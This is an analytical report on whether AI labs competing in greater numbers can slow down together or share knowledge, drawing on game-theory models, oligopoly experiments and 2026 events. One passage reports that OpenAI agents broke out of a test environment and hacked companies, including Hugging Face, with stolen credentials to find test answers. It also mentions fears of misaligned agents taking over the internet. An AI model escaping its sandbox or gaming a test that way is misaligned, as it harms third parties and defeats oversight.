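A simplified calculation with a straight-line demand curve shows where the threshold comes from. The members of the agreement jointly decide how much to sell, and any outsider then responds. The table gives each firm's profit as a percentage of what the whole industry would earn if every firm joined.

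| Firms | Each, if all join | A single holdout | Each remaining member | Each, with no agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 50% | 44% |
| 3 | 33% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 4 | 25% | 25% | 17% | 16% |
| 6 | 17% | 25% | 10% | 8% |

A single holdout always gets 25 percent, because it can expand while the others hold back. With two or three firms, each gets more by joining the agreement. With four, joining and staying out are equally good, and with six, each firm would rather stay out while the other five hold back. Those five would still get slightly more by keeping their agreement than by abandoning it, so a partial agreement could survive.

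Selten's threshold depends on assumptions that fit AI only loosely. The holdout's profit comes from a particular demand curve, and neither the holdout nor the members risk a disaster. If one lab's refusal would make the others abandon the agreement, that lab would get 8 percent instead of 25, and joining would be the better choice even among six.

### Experiments with two to five firms

Laboratory markets test what people do without a binding agreement. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001), in *Two are Few and Four are Many*, reviewed earlier experiments on quantity competition and ran new ones with two, three, four and five firms under the same conditions. Pairs sometimes colluded. Groups of three tended to produce the quantity predicted by the one-shot equilibrium. Groups of four or five never colluded and usually produced at least as much as predicted.

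Oechssler, Roomets and Roth tested whether groups of four need more time to collude by running markets for 1,200 periods. An earlier study had found that fierce competition in the first 25 to 50 periods slowly gave way to collusion. In the 1,200-period markets, pairs of firms followed the same pattern, but no group of four became permanently collusive, and average output with four firms always stayed above the equilibrium level.

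It is less clear that any particular number marks a sharp threshold. Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr (2018), in *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies*, combined a meta-analysis with two experiments on 368 participants in total and found that tacit collusion fell steadily from two firms to three and from three to four. But Horstmann had concluded in a thesis two years earlier, also from a meta-analysis and two experiments, that groups of three and four were equally competitive. The difference between two and four firms is well established, but the difference between three and four seems small enough to depend on the analysis.

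Hanaki and Masiliūnas tested whether the number of firms itself affects restraint, or only the incentives that change with it. In an ordinary market, adding firms changes the gain from cheating and the reward for restraint. They designed a second kind of market in which both stayed the same for groups of two, three and four. The 360 participants each played 20 rounds, always with the same partners. In the table, an output of 1 is the one-shot equilibrium, and lower numbers mean more restraint.

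| Firms | Output, ordinary market | Output, constant incentives | Restrained choices in 20 rounds, constant incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.02 | 0.98 | 5.8 |
| 3 | not tested | 0.99 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 1.30 | 1.00 | 3.0 |

In ordinary markets, four firms were much more competitive than two. With constant incentives, the difference in average output almost disappeared, because people in pairs still chose restraint more often but also made more extreme choices in the other direction. How the researchers labelled the options had a stronger effect than the number of firms.

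The ordinary markets are the better guide to the effect of adding another AI project, because a real newcomer changes the others' incentives. The constant-incentive markets are more relevant to policy, because they suggest that a government could make restraint easier among six labs by reducing what a lab can gain from cheating, without reducing the number of labs. Hanaki and Masiliūnas cite a similar result from experiments on contributions to a shared fund, where people in groups of ten gave less than people in groups of four only when each contribution was also worth less to each member.

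Communication also helps. Participants in most of these experiments couldn't talk to each other, but AI labs can, within the limits of competition law. In *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, Fonseca and Normann (2012) found that talking raised profits for any number of firms. Medium-sized groups gained the most, presumably because pairs can often manage without talking and large groups struggle even when they talk. Three to six labs may therefore have more to gain from talks than two would.

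None of these experiments included the possibility of a shared catastrophe, and that possibility should make restraint more attractive. The participants also played for small sums. They could see exactly what had happened in the previous round, while a lab that suspects a rival of hiding a model usually can't confirm it.

### Who watches whom

If every project checks each of the others, six projects need thirty separate checks, compared with two checks for two projects. Each check costs money and exposes secrets to a competitor.

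More checks also mean more false alarms, and under a grim trigger a single false alarm restarts the race. Suppose each check has an independent 5 percent chance per year of wrongly finding a violation. The yearly chance of at least one false alarm is then about 10 percent with two projects and 79 percent with six. A shared inspector that checks each project once would reduce the six-project chance to 26 percent. The projects could also agree on a milder punishment, such as racing for three months instead of forever, but that would deter violations less.

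If only two projects have an agreement and one sees signs of a violation, it knows the other is responsible. With six, a lab may see signs such as unusually large chip orders through an intermediary without knowing who placed them. Punishing everyone would end the agreement for the five projects that kept to it, and waiting for proof would give the violator more time.

### One lab slowing down alone

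In Gan's three-lab baseline, if one lab cuts the share of its compute spent on research from 50 percent to 0.06 percent without an agreement, the other two cut theirs only to 35 percent. The 0.06 percent level would be best for all three together. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, compared with 6 percent if all three followed the same rule. One lab's restraint therefore achieves 27 percent of the risk reduction of a common rule. For more modest cuts, to 5 or 10 percent of compute, the figure is 28 or 30 percent.

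Gan finds that when one lab slows down slightly, the others do the same only if the prize, divided by the value of the business each lab keeps whether or not it wins, is above N(N − 2), where N is the number of labs. That threshold is 0 for two labs, 3 for three, 8 for four and 24 for six. In his baseline the ratio is 3, so two labs would slow down together, three are exactly at the threshold, and with four or more the others would speed up.

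If one of two labs slows down, the other becomes the favourite and has less to gain from going even faster. If one of six slows down, each of the other five becomes slightly more likely to win but is still far from certain to, which gives it more reason to speed up. This is one of the clearest ways that having more labs could undermine voluntary restraint, although the result applies only to small slowdowns when the labs are nearly level.

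In a rough extension, one lab's restraint achieves less in a larger field even if the other labs don't respond. Suppose every lab causes an equal share of the danger, the starting risk is 75 percent whatever the number of labs, and one lab cuts its research to the level of the common rule while the rest don't change. That cut would achieve 34 percent of the common rule's risk reduction with two labs, 20 percent with three and 9 percent with six.

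By the same arithmetic, five of six labs slowing down together would achieve about 73 percent, so an agreement that one lab refused to join could still be very worthwhile. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends only on the most capable firm. If that also held for six firms, one firm that kept racing at the frontier would eventually bring back all of the danger. The value of a partial agreement depends on whether the danger comes from every project or mainly from the leader.

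Gan also argues that a voluntary pledge by all the labs wouldn't hold, because each would gain by speeding up again. In his model, each lab picks one research share for the whole race, so the others can't punish a lab that breaks the pledge. His conclusion is therefore too pessimistic for labs that can watch and respond to each other. If labs can hide their progress, Fudenberg and Koh's version without a lag is too optimistic.

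### Five conditions for cooperation

Askell and colleagues list five factors that make companies more likely to develop AI responsibly in the expectation that others will do the same. The last column of the table is an inference about how each factor changes with more rivals.

| Factor | Meaning | With more rivals |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | companies expect each other to cooperate | harder, since each must trust more companies |
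| Shared upside | all gain a lot if all cooperate | smaller commercial gain for each, same gain in safety |
| Low exposure | a company loses little if it cooperates and others don't | worse, since several could overtake it |
| Low advantage | a company gains little by cheating | worse, since it could overtake several |
| Shared downside | all lose a lot if nobody cooperates | stronger, if a larger race is more dangerous |

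If a single project that races is enough to spoil an agreement, a project needs more trust in each rival as the number of rivals grows. In the earlier example where racing ahead alone was worth 2.5, a project with one rival did best by slowing down if it thought the rival was at least 67 percent likely to slow down too. For slowing down to remain the best choice, it must be at least 82 percent confident in each of two rivals, or 92 percent confident in each of five, if they choose independently.

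Askell and colleagues propose four ways to make cooperation more likely: correcting harmful misconceptions about AI development, working together on shared research problems, opening more of the development process to oversight, and rewarding companies that follow ethical and safety standards. Oversight should raise trust, and the rewards should reduce the advantage of cheating. None of these measures requires fewer companies, but oversight costs more when there are more companies to oversee.

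### Can several projects isolate a cheat?

A larger group may also have better ways to punish cheating. If there are only two projects, one can retaliate against the other only by racing, which ends all restraint. In a group of six, the other five might continue to restrain themselves and punish only the cheater, for example by refusing it cloud services or persuading shared suppliers and customers to drop it. They could also share the burden of punishing it.

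Ivaldi and colleagues give an example of such targeted retaliation from a European competition case, *Compagnie Maritime Belge*, in which shipping companies allegedly chartered "fighting ships" to compete head to head with one company's ships. Labs that joined forces against a competitor could face a similar legal complaint, even if their purpose was safety.

Retaliation deters cheating only if the cheater loses more from it than it gained by cheating, and if the others are willing to retaliate. Ivaldi and colleagues note that effective retaliation often goes against a firm's short-term interest. When five projects could punish a cheater, each may hope that the other four will take the losses. A cloud provider that refused to serve a cheating lab would lose a large customer, possibly to another member of the group.

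Targeted punishment also has to work quickly. A shipping company that loses money on every voyage may give up, but an AI lab that already has its chips and staff could keep training for months without new suppliers or customers. If the other five can't slow it down in that time, they must either let it pull ahead or start racing again, the same choice a single rival would face.

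## Have competing labs managed to slow down together?

Between June and November 2026, the leaders of four of the five American frontier labs said publicly that AI development should slow down. All five labs signed the same safety document at the White House, and OpenAI temporarily paused some of its work. But by early December the labs hadn't agreed on any common limit on speed, and stronger models were still coming out every few weeks.

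### From June to September

On June 4 Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call for a coordinated way of pausing AI development worldwide, Axios reported. Anthropic expected to slow or pause if other developers near the frontier did so too "in a verifiable manner", according to Lawfare, a website on law and national security. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes the company's argument that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation the company thought was missing.

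Amodei asked for something milder that month in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He proposed that outside experts test every model above a certain amount of compute for four kinds of risk, and that the government be able to block unsafe releases, as it can with aircraft. He thought stricter measures might become necessary, perhaps fairly soon.

On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked into at least two companies. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes how two models used a previously unknown security flaw and stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models were looking for the answers to the test they were taking.

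Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* describes a narrower pause, covering parts of the company's frontier-model development. OpenAI also shut down the unreleased model involved, which it had never intended to sell. OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra in early September, about six weeks after the disclosure.

On July 28 more than 1,200 employees of frontier labs published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but didn't ask any company to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces an estimate that 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff had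 signed, compared with 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. Some of Meta's senior researchers also signed, but SpaceXAI was notably absent.

Amodei went further on September 12. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that labs must slow the rate at which they improve their models, partly because AI had advanced drastically fast since the summer. He also worried that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the whole internet. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, lists his three steps:

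- AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to bring in authoritarian ones.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the other labs' leaders replied within nine hours. Musk wrote "Dario is right". In a post quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), Altman agreed that labs needed to pace the frontier and promised to give evaluators employee-like access. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had made a specific promise, which was to give evaluators access.

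Two days later, President Trump called the premise of the slowdown a "sick conspiracy" (Grech, 2026, *Dario Is Right*). On September 29, he and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump had begun to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

| Date in 2026 | Who | What they committed to | Limit on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 4 | Anthropic | slowing or pausing if other frontier developers verifiably do the same | only if others act too |
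| July | OpenAI | pausing part of its own development | temporary, one lab |
| July 28 | lab employees, with OpenAI's and Anthropic's support | nothing, but they asked for tools to pace AI later | none |
| September 12 | Anthropic and OpenAI | admitting outside evaluators | none |
| September 12 | Musk and Hassabis | nothing specific | none |
| September 29 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia | controls, audits, board oversight and regular meetings | none |

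### What the White House accord requires

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that companies signing the accord should have. First, the company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, both in training and after release, and makes sure the models don't hack into other systems. Second, an internal team checks that this monitoring works. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator also checks it. Fourth, an independent board committee oversees all of this and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

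The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards for AI safety. The accord creates no new legal requirements and has no penalties, though it leaves open that these measures could become law later. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

A company could meet all four requirements while developing AI as fast as it can. The accord might slow a lab indirectly, if an auditor found a serious problem and the board's committee insisted on fixing it before release. But even if every lab had excellent auditors, each would still have the same reason to finish ahead of its rivals.

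Every American frontier lab signed the accord, probably because it required little of them. A lab gains little by staying out of an agreement that doesn't hold the others back, so full participation is only weak evidence that five labs could also agree on a speed limit. The sixth signatory was Nvidia, which sells chips to AI labs and would lose business if they trained fewer models. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had objected to a slowdown two days before Amodei's essay (Parekh 2026, *'All Together Now' in AI*). He still signed the accord, which suggests that it does little to restrict speed. No Chinese lab signed it.

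Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", but Trump's adviser David Sacks treated its goal as already achieved (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

### Did anything slow down?

Release dates don't show a slowdown. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each released at least one new top model within eleven weeks of Amodei's essay, and Google released Gemini 4 Argon the day after the accord.

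But the labs had probably done much of the work on these models before September, so a slowdown in training might not affect releases until 2027. A slowdown would also be hard to detect in benchmark scores this soon. On Epoch AI's index, the frontier had been rising by 14 points a year, or about three points every twelve weeks. If the labs had halved their pace after the essay, it would have risen by about one and a half points in the next twelve weeks instead of three, a difference that is hard to distinguish from the usual jumps between releases.

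Training compute would be a more direct measure, but labs don't publish it regularly, so outsiders can't rule out that a lab is training its next model more slowly than it otherwise would.

The labs have done at least part of what they promised on evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff had employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). These arrangements don't slow anyone down, but they could make a later slowdown easier to verify. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden progress makes pacing break down when the danger is moderate.

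OpenAI also gave up the commercial benefits of going public in 2026. Altman said the company had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. But according to Basu, OpenAI was reported to be seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, so the delay didn't cut off its funding for new models.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, sets out principles for legislation and describes voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken towards them. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), one principle is a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. The speed limit was still a proposal eleven weeks after the labs' leaders had agreed that they should pace the frontier.

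### The antitrust problem

US competition law forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce. A joint promise by AI labs to release models more slowly could therefore be illegal, even if they made it for safety reasons. A Lawfare contributor argued in March that uncertainty about the law discourages labs from working together on safety, and that policymakers could give such cooperation clearer legal protection.

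Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover talks on safety, and Altman said that safety work needn't wait for one. Both could be right, because they may have meant different kinds of work. A lab can invite evaluators or delay a model without asking its rivals. But an agreement between Anthropic and OpenAI not to train anything above a certain size until March, for example, would restrict what both of them sell.

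On September 18 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, arguing that public statements by the companies' leaders in support of a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). If courts accepted that argument, a lab's leader could create legal risk just by agreeing with a competitor on social media. The White House accord doesn't remove this risk, since customers can sue whether or not the president approves of the labs' meetings.

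The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about an exemption. Most of them opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators (*AI & Antitrust*, November 2026). Regulators could use guidance to clarify which conversations are safe without giving labs general permission to coordinate. Guidance would probably be enough for shared testing standards, but a joint limit on training might need more.

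Antitrust law is probably a bigger obstacle to slowing down together for five labs than for two. Two competitors can sometimes restrain themselves without talking, but a group of three to six is more likely to need discussions that antitrust law makes labs afraid to have.

### What one careless rival can change

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each written a safety policy that accounts for less careful rivals. The policies differ in what they allow the lab to do in response to a rival's behaviour.

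Under the *Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI adopted in April 2025, the company may lower its safeguards if even one other developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm what that developer has done, judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It must also remain more protective than the other developer.

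In the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind recommends some of its measures to the whole industry. It reasons that these measures protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection, so whether it adopts them may depend on what the others do. A single careless lab near the frontier would be enough for that condition to fail, though Google could still keep its measures.

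Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, by contrast, includes some commitments that take effect only if other developers do the same. A careless rival can therefore keep these commitments from starting, rather than release Anthropic from them. Anthropic's offer in June to pause is also conditional on other developers pausing.

Conditions like these are harder to meet when more labs are competing. If each of five rivals has an independent 20 percent chance of releasing a dangerous model without proper safeguards, the chance that at least one of them will is 67 percent.

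If every lab had a policy like OpenAI's, carelessness could also spread. One lab with very weak safeguards would allow all the others to lower theirs to just above its level. OpenAI's condition about not increasing the risk of severe harm is meant to prevent this, but each lab would judge for itself whether it met the condition. A lab under pressure could easily persuade itself that a second dangerous model would add little risk when one was already available.

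### Would a slowdown protect the largest labs?

Some critics think the labs want to slow down for commercial reasons. Doctorow (2026), in *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, argues that customers can switch between chatbots at almost no cost, so a lab that has just paid for a new model loses its customers as soon as a rival releases a better one, and must then pay for another. The labs could escape this cycle only by promising not to compete, which would be illegal and would leave the market to cheap Chinese models. He suggests they may be using fear of superintelligence to get both permission to cooperate and protection from China.

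In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Amodei also compared outside evaluators to bank regulators. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replies that these regulators have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. He adds that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

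Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reports for NPR that some critics fear a slowdown would entrench the frontier labs just when many others were trying to catch up. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, compares Amodei's proposals to letting makers of brand-name drugs design the approval process for generics. According to Nolan (2026), small labs already had a complaint by August, when the government and the largest companies agreed on a voluntary framework for frontier models and the government kept its rules private.

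Amodei answers that the effect of regulation depends on what it contains. Fortune (2026) reported him as saying that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that disadvantage frontier companies by slowing them down. The mandatory testing he proposes would apply only above a compute threshold, which would exempt most small developers but not one about to catch up with the leaders.

Whether a slowdown protects the leaders depends mostly on who has to slow down. Suppose a follower is six months behind. If only the leaders work at half speed for a year, they make six months' worth of progress while the follower makes twelve and catches up. If everyone works at half speed, the follower is still six months' worth of progress behind at the end of the year, and closing that gap at half speed would take another year. The critics are therefore right that a uniform speed limit protects the leaders,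 but a limit on only the most capable models would help followers catch up.

Doctorow's account fits the labs' finances well, but it doesn't explain everything they did. If the labs mainly wanted relief from spending, the accord failed, because it lets them all keep spending. Many of the people who asked for a slowdown were researchers rather than executives. One of them, Jacob Coxon, left Anthropic in September because he thought both it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". A company can easily have both a commercial motive and a real fear of disaster, and either one would lead it to ask for a common rule.

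The labs' lobbying is better evidence against them than their motives are. New York state assembly member Alex Bores pointed out that OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. OpenAI replied that it was working on safeguards governments didn't yet require, such as a policy for reporting serious incidents.

### The number of labs, China or money

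Having five American labs didn't prevent agreement in principle. Four of their leaders supported pacing on the same day, and the fifth lab, Meta, signed the accord seventeen days later. It is less clear that two labs alone would have slowed down. Anthropic and OpenAI had the strongest models for most of the year and both said they wanted to pace, but they made no deal with each other. They had reason to hesitate, because Google was close enough to overtake them both. The number of labs mattered mainly because no one or two of them could slow the frontier by themselves.

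The Trump administration cited China as its reason for refusing. "We can't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, because the Chinese wouldn't. Amodei accepted a version of this argument, writing that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will pull ahead.

But the best Chinese labs were probably four to eight months behind. The American labs could have agreed to slow down for two or three months and still have been ahead, but they didn't slow down together at all. Fear of China therefore explains the lack of a long slowdown much better than the lack of a short one. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years and so require an agreement with China. He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate. Amodei considers a pause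 infeasible and undesirable.

The effect of financial pressure is harder to separate from the effect of the number of labs. According to Basu, Anthropic's leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and Axios reported that roughly 40 percent of the stock market was tied to AI. With that much at stake, investors would want growth even from a monopolist. But a monopolist could release its next model three months late without losing its customers, while any one of five competing labs might lose many customers if it did the same.

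The most direct reason the labs didn't slow down together is that nobody made them. They asked for a rule that would bind all of them at once, but the government gave them a voluntary accord on controls and audits. Without a binding rule, having more labs makes each lab's own restraint less useful and makes private talks both more necessary and more legally risky. With one, it would matter much less whether there were two American labs or five.

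The clearest cases of restraint in 2026 came from single labs. Anthropic held back Claude Mythos in April and OpenAI paused part of its development in July, each because of something its own models could do or had done. Neither waited for its rivals to join. We can't tell from a single year what two labs would have done in the same position. As a rough judgement, a short joint slowdown would have been somewhat more likely with two American labs than with five, but a long one would still have been unlikely, because China and opposition from the White House would have been obstacles for two labs as well.

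## Do more competitors share more or less of what they learn?

Most of the labs that couldn't agree to slow down in 2026 had already agreed to warn each other about dangerous uses of their models. Sharing knowledge is often easier than slowing down because a lab can do it without losing time. The risk depends on what the lab shares and how many rivals receive it.

### Three kinds of knowledge

A capability finding helps a lab build a stronger model, for example through a better training method. A safety finding makes models less likely to cause harm, for example by exposing a trick that gets past their safeguards. A progress fact is information about how far a lab has got, such as what its unreleased models can do.

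| What a lab shares | Who gains | Who may lose | With five rivals instead of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability finding | rivals and their customers | the lab that shares it | it gives up its lead over five labs at once |
| Safety finding | every lab and the public | the lab that paid for the work | more labs benefit, and more can leave the work to others |
| Progress fact | governments, and rivals checking an agreement | a leader whose rivals respond by speeding up | a full picture requires six labs to disclose, not two |

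The contest formula in Gan's model gives a rough estimate of how much a lab gains by keeping a capability finding secret. Suppose all labs are level and one makes a finding that would put it six months ahead. In the model's baseline, secrecy raises that lab's chance of winning the prize from 50 to 61 percent if it has one rival, and from 17 to 24 percent if it has five. If the lab published instead, its chance would be lower by 18 percent in relative terms with one rival and by 30 percent with five, so secrecy is proportionally more valuable in a larger field.

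A larger field also makes private swaps more attractive. Suppose two of six labs each have such a finding, and the two findings add up to a year's head start. If they swap, each lab's chance of winning rises from 22 to 28 percent, and the other four labs' chances fall. If they were the only two labs, the swap would leave both at 50 percent.

The effect of sharing information about progress is harder to judge. Knowing that a race is close can make it more dangerous, but an agreement to slow down is harder to keep when labs hide their progress. Disclosure is therefore more useful once the labs have such an agreement and need to check that the others are keeping it.

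### Who pays for a safety finding?

Suppose a safety finding costs 1 to produce and is worth 0.6 to each lab that has it. A lab that paid for it alone would lose 0.4, so no lab would. But the finding is worth 1.2 to two labs together and 3.6 to six. Each extra lab adds 0.6 to the total benefit and almost nothing to the cost, because knowledge is cheap to copy.

The table shows what happens if the labs split the cost equally, and what a single lab gets if it refuses to pay.

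| Labs | Joint gain after costs | Each lab's gain if all pay | Gain of a lab that refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0, because the other lab won't pay alone |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 0.43 | 0.60 |

With two labs, both must pay for a finding to be produced, so each has a reason to pay. With six, any two can cover the cost, so up to four could refuse and still get the finding. If more than four refuse, nobody produces it, and the group misses a joint gain thirteen times as large as the one available to two labs.

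The labs could share the finding only with those that paid, which would remove the reward for refusing to pay. But a lab without the finding would be more likely to cause a disaster that hurt everyone, so the others might not want to withhold it.

Labs also produce some safety findings for their own use, and then only have to decide whether to share them. In Gan's main model, where equal labs cause equal shares of the danger, a lab that keeps a safety finding to itself achieves half of the possible reduction in danger with one rival but only a sixth with five. So although more rivals make new safety research harder to fund, they strengthen the case for sharing existing findings.

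Labs that share safety findings may use part of the added safety to go faster. Gan calculates what happens if safety research becomes 25 percent more productive, as it might if three labs shared their findings. If the labs didn't speed up, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But they respond by raising the share of compute they spend on capability research from 50 to 61 percent, so the risk falls only to 66 percent, about three quarters of the possible reduction.

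### Publishing every capability finding at once

In Gan's model, sharing capability findings can slow a race down. He considers an ideal form of open source in which every lab publishes each capability finding immediately, so all the labs work from the same knowledge and reach every stage together. This removes the contest, because a lab that does more research advances its rivals as much as itself and can't improve its odds of winning the prize.

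Full publication also removes the hazard externality. If one of three labs raises its research share by three percentage points, the average share rises by one point. The industry becomes faster and more dangerous, just as if all three labs had raised theirs by one point. The lab therefore weighs speed against danger in the same proportions as the whole industry would.

The table compares labs' racing hurdles, in percent per month. A lab's racing hurdle is how much one more month of delay must reduce the danger before the lab accepts the delay. The figures for six labs come from extending Gan's formulas.

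| Labs | Private findings | Private findings, no contest | Everything published at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 8.3 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 10.6 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 14.0 | 1.50 | 0.25 |

The hurdle under full publication is the same for any number of labs, so publication changes behaviour most when many labs compete. With three labs, full publication lowers the risk of catastrophe as much as a common rule on research shares would.

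Gan names three ways real releases fall short of this ideal, one of which is delay. A lab that publishes each finding six months late keeps a six-month head start, which brings back part of the contest. Many open-weight releases have this problem, because a lab can use a model internally for months before publishing it.

A lab does best if it reads everything its rivals publish and withholds its own results, and with five rivals instead of one it has five times as much to read. If each lab independently had a 90 percent chance of publishing everything, the chance that all of them would do so is 81 percent with two labs and 53 percent with six. Gan doesn't claim that labs would publish without enforcement, and an inspector would find it much harder to spot an unpublished idea than an unreported data centre.

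Published findings also reach foreign rivals, which Gan's model leaves out. If American labs published everything and Chinese labs didn't, the Chinese labs could combine the American findings with their own. Sharing findings only among American labs would require preventing leaks abroad, which is difficult when thousands of people at five companies have access.

### Openness and a tighter race

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom took a much less favourable view of publishing capability research. He argued that if all labs have the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the frontier when the most dangerous systems arrive.

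A leader in such a race may be unable to pause. Bostrom gives the example of a safety method that takes six months to build and test after the rest of an AI is finished. A team that did this work might lose its lead to a less careful team. With enough competitors, at least one would probably skip the work, and a larger group would also find it harder to agree that nobody should. The same problem arises if safety makes an AI much slower, since a leader can accept the slowdown only if it is far ahead.

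Gan and Bostrom disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about what a lab can still do after publication. In Gan's ideal case, the labs are equal and no lab can do anything to change that. In Bostrom's, they are nearly equal, but a lab with more chips or one last private idea can still win, so a small lead is valuable and easy to lose.

The effect of openness may therefore reverse as labs publish more. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public capabilities, halving the leader's lead halves its safety level, so partial publication would make the race more dangerous. Only near-complete publication would bring the benefits that Gan describes. The American labs keep most of their methods private and have unequal amounts of compute, so Bostrom's argument is the better guide to what slightly more openness would do now.

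Bostrom allowed that publishing early may do little harm, because the knowledge would have spread anyway before the final stage of a race. A lab could therefore start open and close later. But one of the main reasons to be open is to convince rivals that the lab will share the benefits of advanced AI, and openness won't convince them if they expect the lab to close. He considered openness about safety techniques clearly good, as long as it didn't reveal too much else. He thought openness about capabilities would help governments and the public prepare but might also intensify the race.

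Competition for staff pushes labs towards publishing. Bostrom points out that researchers prefer employers who let them publish, because publishing builds their reputations. This pressure could grow if more labs compete for the same people, even though each lab would have more to lose by publishing. Labs behind the frontier have less to lose, which may help explain why most of the leading Chinese developers release their models' weights.

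### Rushing to release, or letting a rival go first

A lab also shares knowledge when it releases a model, because its rivals can see what goes wrong. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study how this affects the timing of releases. In their model, two firms each have a technology that may be unsafe. A firm can deploy it in the first period, which reveals whether it is safe, or spend that period on private tests that may miss a problem. A firm that deploys an unsafe technology withdraws it and pays for part of the harm. If the technology is safe, the firm keeps more than half of the market when its rival enters later.

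To apply their formulas, suppose that each technology has a 55 percent chance of being unsafe, tests are perfect, and a first mover keeps 80 percent of the market. A firm serving the whole market earns 1 per period if its technology is safe and loses 1 if it is unsafe. Deploying early therefore loses 0.10 on average in the first period (0.45 − 0.55). The two firms together would do better to wait for the tests. But if both technologies turn out to be safe, a firm that deployed first has an extra 30 percent of the market in the second period.

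- **Unrelated technologies:** Both are safe about 20 percent of the time, so the expected gain from being first is 0.06. That is too little to make a firm go first alone. If its rival is also deploying, though, they share the early loss and each loses only 0.05, so it is worth joining in. Either both wait or both rush for fear of missing out.
- **Identical technologies:** Both are safe 45 percent of the time, so the expected gain is 0.135. Each firm deploys early whatever the other does.

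Similar technology makes a rush more likely here because a firm whose product works can expect its rival's to work too, and so has more to gain from claiming customers first.

Poor tests can have the opposite effect. Suppose two identical technologies have a 60 percent chance of being unsafe, tests catch only 75 percent of unsafe technologies, and a first mover keeps 60 percent of the market. The table shows one firm's expected profit.

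| | Rival deploys now | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm deploys now** | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| **Firm waits** | 0.16 | 0.07 |

Each firm prefers to wait whatever the other does, because the rival's experience would show whether its own technology is safe. So both wait and earn 0.07 each, although each would have earned 0.10 if both had deployed. In this riskier setting, Choi and colleagues find that greater similarity generally makes waiting more likely. They call the result insufficient entry, but they judge it only by the firms' joint profits. If a failure would do enormous harm to everyone else, waiting is better for society.

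Openness could make labs more or less likely to rush. Labs that use each other's published methods will build more similar systems, which encourages a rush when the risk is moderate. But Choi and colleagues suggest that open models also weaken the first mover's advantage by giving customers cheap alternatives. In the first example, if the technologies were identical but the first mover kept only 60 percent of the market, the expected gain from being first would fall to 0.045, and both firms would wait.

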